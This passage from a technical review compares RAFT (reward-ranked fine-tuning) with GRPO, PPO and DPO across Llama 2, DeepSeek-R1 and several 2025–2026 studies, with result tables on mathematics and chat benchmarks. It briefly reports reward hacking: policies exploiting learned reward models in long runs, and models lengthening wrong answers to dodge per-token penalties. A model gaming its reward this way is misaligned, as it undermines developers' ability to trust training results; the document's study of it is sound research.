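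The chapter's code runs such a round on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It includes a random-selection control that would be valuable in any RAFT project. One configuration trains on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and its control trains on a randomly chosen answer to each prompt. A second pair compares the highest-scoring answers overall with answers chosen at random. All four configurations reuse the same stored answers and scores, so the control requires only an extra round of SFT.

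If the model trained on top-scoring answers does no better than the one trained on random answers, the reward model isn't helping. Comparing the trained model only with the starting model could miss this, because SFT on a model's own answers can change its behaviour without any useful ranking. For example, it can make the model more certain or teach it to finish its answers properly.

Lambert suggests also varying the number of answers and the temperature, and notes that extra answers help only if the reward model can score good ones above bad ones. Reusing all the SFT prompts is the simplest choice but can cause overfitting. Sorting the answers by length before scoring them saves time, because a batch of similar lengths needs less padding. Both points also apply to the other toolkits.

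### Who has used the method

The best evidence that the method is widely used comes from large developers with their own code. Touvron and colleagues built four versions of Llama 2-Chat with it, and Meta used it again for Llama 3. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes how DeepSeek used rejection sampling to produce 600,000 reasoning examples for R1. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other kinds, ran SFT on the mixture, and then returned to reinforcement learning. It used rejection sampling to make training data between two stages of reinforcement learning, not to replace either stage.

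Lambert's list of prominent users includes *WebGPT* and Anthropic's early assistant. Both projects used a reward model to pick the answer a person saw, which is weak evidence for fine-tuning on the picked answers.

The open toolkits provide much less evidence. Lin and colleagues used LMFlow for their study of forgetting, but they were not independent of RAFT's authors. Diao and colleagues name two specialist models that other researchers trained with LMFlow, AstroLLaMA-Chat for astronomy and MarineGPT for marine biology, but do not say that either used RAFT. Hu and colleagues tested OpenRLHF by using GPT-4 to compare trained models with the SFT model on 160 prompts. The PPO model won 63.5% of the time and the DPO model 60.1%. They give no win rate for rejection sampling.

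Small groups may still have used these scripts without publishing anything, and many probably wrote their own, since sampling, scoring and SFT are all standard tasks. This may also be partly why OpenRLHF could drop its script, because users can reproduce most of it with a short program, which is much harder for PPO.

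## 2025 and 2026: comparisons with GRPO on tasks with checkable answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model trained largely with GRPO on mathematics, code and logic problems. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used no learned reward model for those problems because the policy learns to exploit such a model in long runs, and retraining it takes substantial compute. A program that compares a final answer with the known correct one is much harder to exploit. Much of the research comparing training algorithms, including tests of RAFT, then moved from chat to problems with checkable answers. In these tests, RAFT's results range from nearly equal to GRPO's to clearly worse.

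### From ranking answers to filtering them

A learned reward model can nearly always rank a prompt's answers from best to worst, but a checker only marks each one right or wrong, so all the right answers tie for first place. Xiong and colleagues keep every right answer and discard the rest, so their version of RAFT filters answers instead of ranking them. If no answer is right, they drop the prompt from that round.

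A meaningless difference of a hundredth of a point in score can no longer decide which answer is selected. But, as with RAFT++ in ROLL, easy problems supply more examples than hard ones, and a correct guess after faulty reasoning counts as much as a sound solution.

### How GRPO weights right and wrong answers

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, draws a group of answers to each prompt and weights each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers get 1, wrong ones get 0, and a share $p$ of the group is right, the weight is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a right answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. For groups of eight, that gives the following:

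| Right answers in the group | GRPO, each right answer | GRPO, each wrong answer | RAFT, each right answer | RAFT, each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 1 | – |

GRPO gives the most weight to rare outcomes within a group, reinforcing a rare correct answer and discouraging a rare wrong one. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong provides no training signal.

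The two columns of weights look very different, but on average the methods push the model in the same direction. Let $P(x)$ be the model's chance of solving problem $x$. For the first update after sampling, and leaving aside any adjustment for answer length, the average update from K answers is

$$K\,(\bar w_{\text{right}}-\bar w_{\text{wrong}})\,\nabla P(x)$$

where $\bar w_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar w_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average weights that right and wrong answers receive. This follows because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so pushing down the wrong ones has the same average effect as pushing up the right ones. The bracket is 1 for RAFT. For GRPO with groups of eight it lies between about 1.9, for problems that the model solves half the time, and 2.6, for very hard and very easy ones. GRPO therefore puts somewhat more weight on hard problems, but that is a modest difference.

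Any large gap between the methods should then have another cause. Real updates use a handful of answers instead of the average over all possible answers, and the model often takes several steps on the same answers, which become outdated as it changes.

### Near equality in April 2025

Xiong and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the RAFT paper, trained Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Meta's instruction-tuned model LLaMA-3.2-3B. The problems came from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from Chinese school exercises to olympiad questions. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program scored each answer 1 or −1. They tuned the batch sizes and learning rate for every algorithm. The table gives the average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers to each problem.

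| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | – |

Plain RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's improvement on the Qwen model and 84% on the LLaMA model, while RAFT++ achieved 99% and 95%. Each method has only one score, with no measure of spread between runs, so the order of the top three on Qwen is weak evidence of which is best. The 4-point gap between plain RAFT and GRPO on that model is more likely to be real.

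PPO did worse than GRPO and RAFT++ on both models but slightly better than plain RAFT. Its performance depends heavily on its settings here too. DeepSeek found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics when one setting of the advantage estimate was at its usual default of 0.95, but came close to GRPO when that setting was 1.0.

### What RAFT++ adds

Plain RAFT gives every token of a kept answer a weight of 1, however many steps the model has already taken on that batch. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio $\rho_t$ and clipping. For kept answers, its objective reduces to the average of

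$$\min(\rho_t,\;1+\epsilon)$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token that had a probability of 10% gets no further push once it reaches 12%, until the model draws new answers. The 2023 versions of RAFT lacked this protection against stale answers.

Clipping matters more than the ratio. When Xiong and colleagues used the ratio without clipping, training reward fell below that of plain RAFT. They suggest that a few very large updates cause the drop. The gradient of $\rho_t$ is $\rho_t\nabla\log\pi$, so without clipping, a token that has already become twice as likely gets twice the weight at the next step, which would produce such updates.

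Ahmadian and colleagues had found that clipping made hardly any difference in RLHF. Both results may be right, because Ahmadian's models started from SFT on the task, whereas the Qwen model here was a base model that had to change much more during training. Someone using RAFT for chat could therefore try plain RAFT first and add clipping if they take many steps per round.

### Fast at first, then a plateau

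RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, but its progress then slowed sharply and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, entropy, which measures how varied a model's token choices are, fell much faster in the RAFT++ model than in the GRPO model. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a model with low entropy tries too few different solutions to discover better ones, and that training on wrong answers helps maintain variety.

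Easy problems probably contribute to this. When all four answers to a problem are right, GRPO skips the problem, while RAFT trains on all four. The model can already solve the problem, so the training mostly makes the wordings it sampled more likely. After a hundred rounds, the model may write nearly the same solution each time.

Xiong and colleagues stabilized entropy without training on wrong answers. On the LLaMA model, they raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower limit unchanged, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability a little faster. The model did better late in training than with ordinary RAFT++.

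Dong and colleagues saw no comparable loss of variety in chat, but their runs were much shorter, using 20,000 to 37,000 prompts in total, compared with about 102,000 for 100 iterations here. A typical RAFT chat run would end well before this plateau.

### Prompts with no right answer

To find out why GRPO beat plain REINFORCE, Xiong and colleagues added parts of GRPO to REINFORCE one at a time, using the LLaMA model. Dropping prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong brought the largest gain. Dropping prompts whose answers were all right helped little, as did dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage comes from leaving certain prompts out of training. Reinforce-Rej, which drops both kinds of prompt and uses no normalization, matched GRPO in the table above and stayed closer to the starting model.

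The scoring helps explain this result. When a wrong answer scores −1, REINFORCE makes all four answers to a problem the model can't solve less likely, without indicating which answer would be better. If wrong answers scored 0, those four would have no effect on training. They have no effect in RAFT under either score, so RAFT already has the benefit that Xiong and colleagues credit to GRPO, which is probably why the results for RAFT and GRPO were so close.

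One of their tests doesn't fit the explanation well. When every answer to a prompt is wrong, subtracting the average reward gives each answer a weight of zero, which also drops the prompt. Yet they report that this change alone did not improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. Either the way the trainer averages over the remaining prompts matters, or something else in GRPO also helps. The ablation therefore supports dropping prompts whose answers are all wrong, but it doesn't fully explain GRPO.

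### GRPO as filtered fine-tuning

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO is itself a form of filtered fine-tuning. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, and with right-or-wrong rewards each prompt has only two weights, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. If the KL penalty is negligible, the update amounts to SFT on the right answers plus the reverse of SFT on the wrong ones. On GSM8K and Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, they tested two simple substitutes that draw answers from the current model. One trains only on right answers, much as RAFT does, and the other also makes wrong answers less likely.

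| Model and task | GRPO | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9% | 51.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 57.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.6% | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7% | 44.0% | 37.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4% | 53.6% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.0% | 56.9% | 54.9% |

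The version trained on both right and wrong answers gives fairly good support to the claim that GRPO is "just" filtered fine-tuning. The version that resembles RAFT, which discards wrong answers, trails GRPO by 2.6 to 4.7 points on GSM8K, and its results on Countdown range from 6 points ahead to 18 behind. So the claim holds only if the model also trains on the wrong answers. Wrong answers alone are not enough either, since a model trained only to avoid them did about as well as the others on GSM8K but scored zero on Countdown.

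Training on wrong answers can make them longer. The standard form of GRPO divides an answer's weight by its number of tokens, so a weight of −1 becomes −0.01 per token for a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.001 for one of 1,000. The model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty by making wrong answers longer. In Samineni and colleagues' Countdown runs, wrong answers grew much longer under GRPO and under the version that used both right and wrong answers, but not when the model trained only on right ones.

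### A clear win for GRPO on 100 problems

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO on the same small sets of problems. Each problem describes a chain of operations on a range of integers. For example, a problem might be to take the odd multiples of 7 between 10 and 60, replace each with the sum of its digits, and add the results, which gives 24.

Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA on three sets: 100 problems that were easy for the model, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the model had solved one to seven times in eight tries. For rejection sampling, Chaudhry had the base model write 192 answers to each problem before training and kept all the correct ones. GRPO drew fresh answers at each of 300 steps. Each method drew 19,200 answers per set, except that rejection sampling drew 14,016 on the curated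 set.

Each result below is an average of three runs, measured on 300 new problems with the model always choosing its most likely next token. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| 100 mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| 73 curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |
| 73 curated, three rounds of sampling | 70.1% | – | 7.7 points |

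Poor tuning of rejection sampling is unlikely to explain the gap, because rejection sampling got 27 tuning runs while GRPO used a single published recipe with small changes. Answer length does not explain it either. Answers that hit the length limit counted as wrong, and the GRPO models hit it more often, but they still led by at least 6 points when Chaudhry resolved every such case in favor of rejection sampling. On harder problems with longer ranges, so many GRPO answers hit the limit that Chaudhry draws no conclusion.

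Choosing the right problems recovered none of GRPO's 10.9-point lead, although Chaudhry had predicted before any training that it would recover most of it. Rejection sampling did recover 3.2 points, or about 30%, when it drew new answers from the latest model in each of three rounds. That figure is uncertain because scoring the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, and the three-round version also trained for more steps.

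### Why the two studies disagree

Xiong and colleagues drew new answers in each of well over a hundred iterations. Chaudhry's main version never drew new answers, and the repeated version used three rounds. This is the most obvious difference between the two studies, and the three-round result suggests that it matters. That also fits earlier results with chat rewards, where a single round of sampling barely improved on SFT and frequent updates raised the reward.

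Chaudhry's version also trained mostly on easy problems. It kept every correct answer, with no limit per problem, so only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept from the mixed set came from the hard third. GRPO's gains came mainly from hard problems, where the base model scored 29%, the rejection-sampling models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. The April 2023 version of RAFT had the same fault when it ranked answers across prompts. Xiong and colleagues' version kept at most four answers per problem, which limits the imbalance. Keeping one answer per problem, as RAFT does in chat, would remove it.

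The small number of problems probably widened the gap further. With only 100, GRPO returned to each one about 24 times. The share of its answer groups on the mixed set that were all right or all wrong rose from 26–29% at the start to 61–70% by the end, so training shifted automatically toward problems that still produced both right and wrong answers. Rejection sampling kept training on the same answers to the same easy problems for several passes. Repetition is much less of a concern with 860,000 problems.

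Wrong answers can't explain the disagreement on their own, since GRPO used them in both studies and RAFT in neither, though they may account for part of GRPO's lead in each. The choice of metric doesn't explain the disagreement either. Xiong and colleagues scored randomly sampled answers, and by a similar measure Chaudhry's gap is even larger, with GRPO models averaging 70% to 77% and single-round rejection-sampling models 51% to 54%.

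The studies are therefore compatible, as Chaudhry also argues. RAFT comes close to GRPO when it resamples constantly and has plenty of problems, but not when it trains on one large batch of answers to a few problems. The natural next test would be to run RAFT on Chaudhry's 100 problems, resampling at every step and keeping one answer per problem.

In this setting, GRPO improved the model's chance of success on the first attempt, which is also what RAFT aims for, but did not teach it to solve new kinds of problem. Given 64 attempts, the base model solved 98% of a sample of test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

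### Rejection sampling inside DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used both methods in one model and selected answers at two points. Before the main training, it drew answers from R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO alone, and kept those that were correct and readable. Another model then rewrote them, and people checked the rewrites. This produced a few thousand examples for a first round of SFT.

The larger selection, which produced the 600,000 reasoning examples, came after the first stage of GRPO. For some prompts, no simple rule could check the answer, so DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, compared the answer with a reference. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. A filter can enforce these readability standards directly, whereas GRPO needs a numerical reward for each one. DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly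 lowered performance.

After SFT on these answers and the 200,000 other examples, a second stage of GRPO followed. DeepSeek's scores from each point show what the stages contributed:

| Benchmark | After first GRPO stage | After rejection sampling and SFT | After second GRPO stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
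| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

On the chat benchmarks, the second GRPO stage raised scores far more than the SFT stage did. This is weak evidence against reward-ranked selection for chat, because the SFT stage used selected answers only for reasoning prompts. Much of its other data came from DeepSeek-V3's own SFT collection. The chat gains may also come partly from training on criteria similar to the benchmark's. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons that DeepSeek-V3 made using the Arena-Hard judging prompt, so the GRPO stage rewarded answers by a standard close to the one Arena-Hard uses.

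The second stage had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the learned preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

### Which findings carry over to chat

GRPO's slow but lasting progress matters less in chat training, where reward hacking limits the length of a run. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts with a learned reward, using GRPO and a related algorithm called DPPO. Between steps 150 and 450, GRPO's reward rose from 36.7 to 45.2 and DPPO's from 51.3 to 70.3, but the later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval 2.0. The paper therefore reports results from step 150, when GRPO had raised the win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 59% to 77%. If chat training has to stop that early, a method that learns quickly and then levels off is at little disadvantage.

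Resampling also helps on real user prompts, where a learned reward model scores the answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this setting, using DPO on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. They varied how often they sampled new answers. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with two versions of GPT-4 as judge.

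| Training | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| DPO, answers drawn once | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| DPO, new answers every 10 steps | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| DPO, new answers every step | 83.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO, new answers every step | 75.2% | 55.0% |

Drawing new answers every ten steps gave nearly all the benefit of drawing them at every step. On mathematics, even every 100 steps was enough. This is encouraging for RAFT, which also works in rounds, though a method that trains on rejected answers may suffer more from stale answers. The result also suggests an easy extension. Because RAFT already scores all K answers, a trainer could save the worst as well as the best and run DPO on the pair, which would keep sampling and training separate.

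The advice to drop prompts that got no right answer is harder to apply with a learned reward, which has no pass mark because human comparisons don't determine how scores for different prompts relate. Zeng and colleagues point out that fixing the reward of one reference answer per prompt settles this. A trainer could score the SFT model's usual answer to each prompt and keep the best new answer only if it beats that score by some margin. This would skip prompts on which the model hasn't improved, but it wouldn't catch prompts on which every answer, including the reference, is dangerous.

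GRPO's normalization also behaves differently with learned rewards. Four answers with rewards of 2.02, 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99 get weights of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as answers with rewards of 8, 4, 0 and −4. Like RAFT, GRPO can therefore make large updates based on differences that are mostly noise. This can't happen when every answer is either right or wrong, so the mathematics studies don't test for it. RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give the first four answers weights close to zero.

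Rare bad answers are a concern for RAFT whatever the source of the reward. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, analyze an idealized model that can give only a good or a bad answer. If $q$ is the probability of the bad one, SFT on the good answer lowers it at a rate proportional to

$$q^2(1-q)$$

When $q$ falls from 10% to 1%, RAFT's rate drops by a factor of about 90. Methods such as DPO that push the bad answer down directly have a rate closer to $q(1-q)$, apart from a factor that shrinks more slowly. Over the same range, $q(1-q)$ drops by a factor of only about 9. A real model has very many possible answers, so the exact rates won't hold, but the argument suggests that RAFT is poorly suited to removing the last few dangerous replies from a model that is already mostly safe.

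Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes and found that their ranking depended on model size. With 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO, a relative of DPO, came last of the five main methods on GSM8K, 16 points behind SFT. With 7 billion, it came first of the five methods tested, 9 points ahead of SFT. The methods differed by up to 19 points on GSM8K, the training task, but by only about half a point on harder mathematics and on general multiple-choice tests. Li did not test RAFT or chat, but these results suggest that a lead of a few points on one model and one kind of problem is a poor basis for choosing a chat algorithm.

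### Recent comparisons on chat

*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) also compared algorithms on chat with a learned reward, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GRPO reached a reward of 0.236 and PPO 0.211, with spreads of 0.023 and 0.046, so the difference may be due to chance. GRPO's KL divergence from the starting model was roughly twice PPO's and kept growing, while PPO's leveled off. For a group worried about forgetting or reward hacking, the difference in KL divergence may matter more than the reward.

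In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), ordinary DPO on fixed answers had a win rate of 82% on AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 86% for an online method that drew four answers per prompt. The methods also used different loss functions, so resampling may not explain the whole gain.

Neither of these studies includes RAFT, nor do the chat experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues or those in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The most direct comparison of RAFT with a critic-free algorithm on chat is therefore still the February 2024 comparison with RLOO, which used at most four answers per prompt and models that are now several generations old. RAFT would be easy to add to Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, because their software already samples and scores the answers and would only have to run SFT on the best one.
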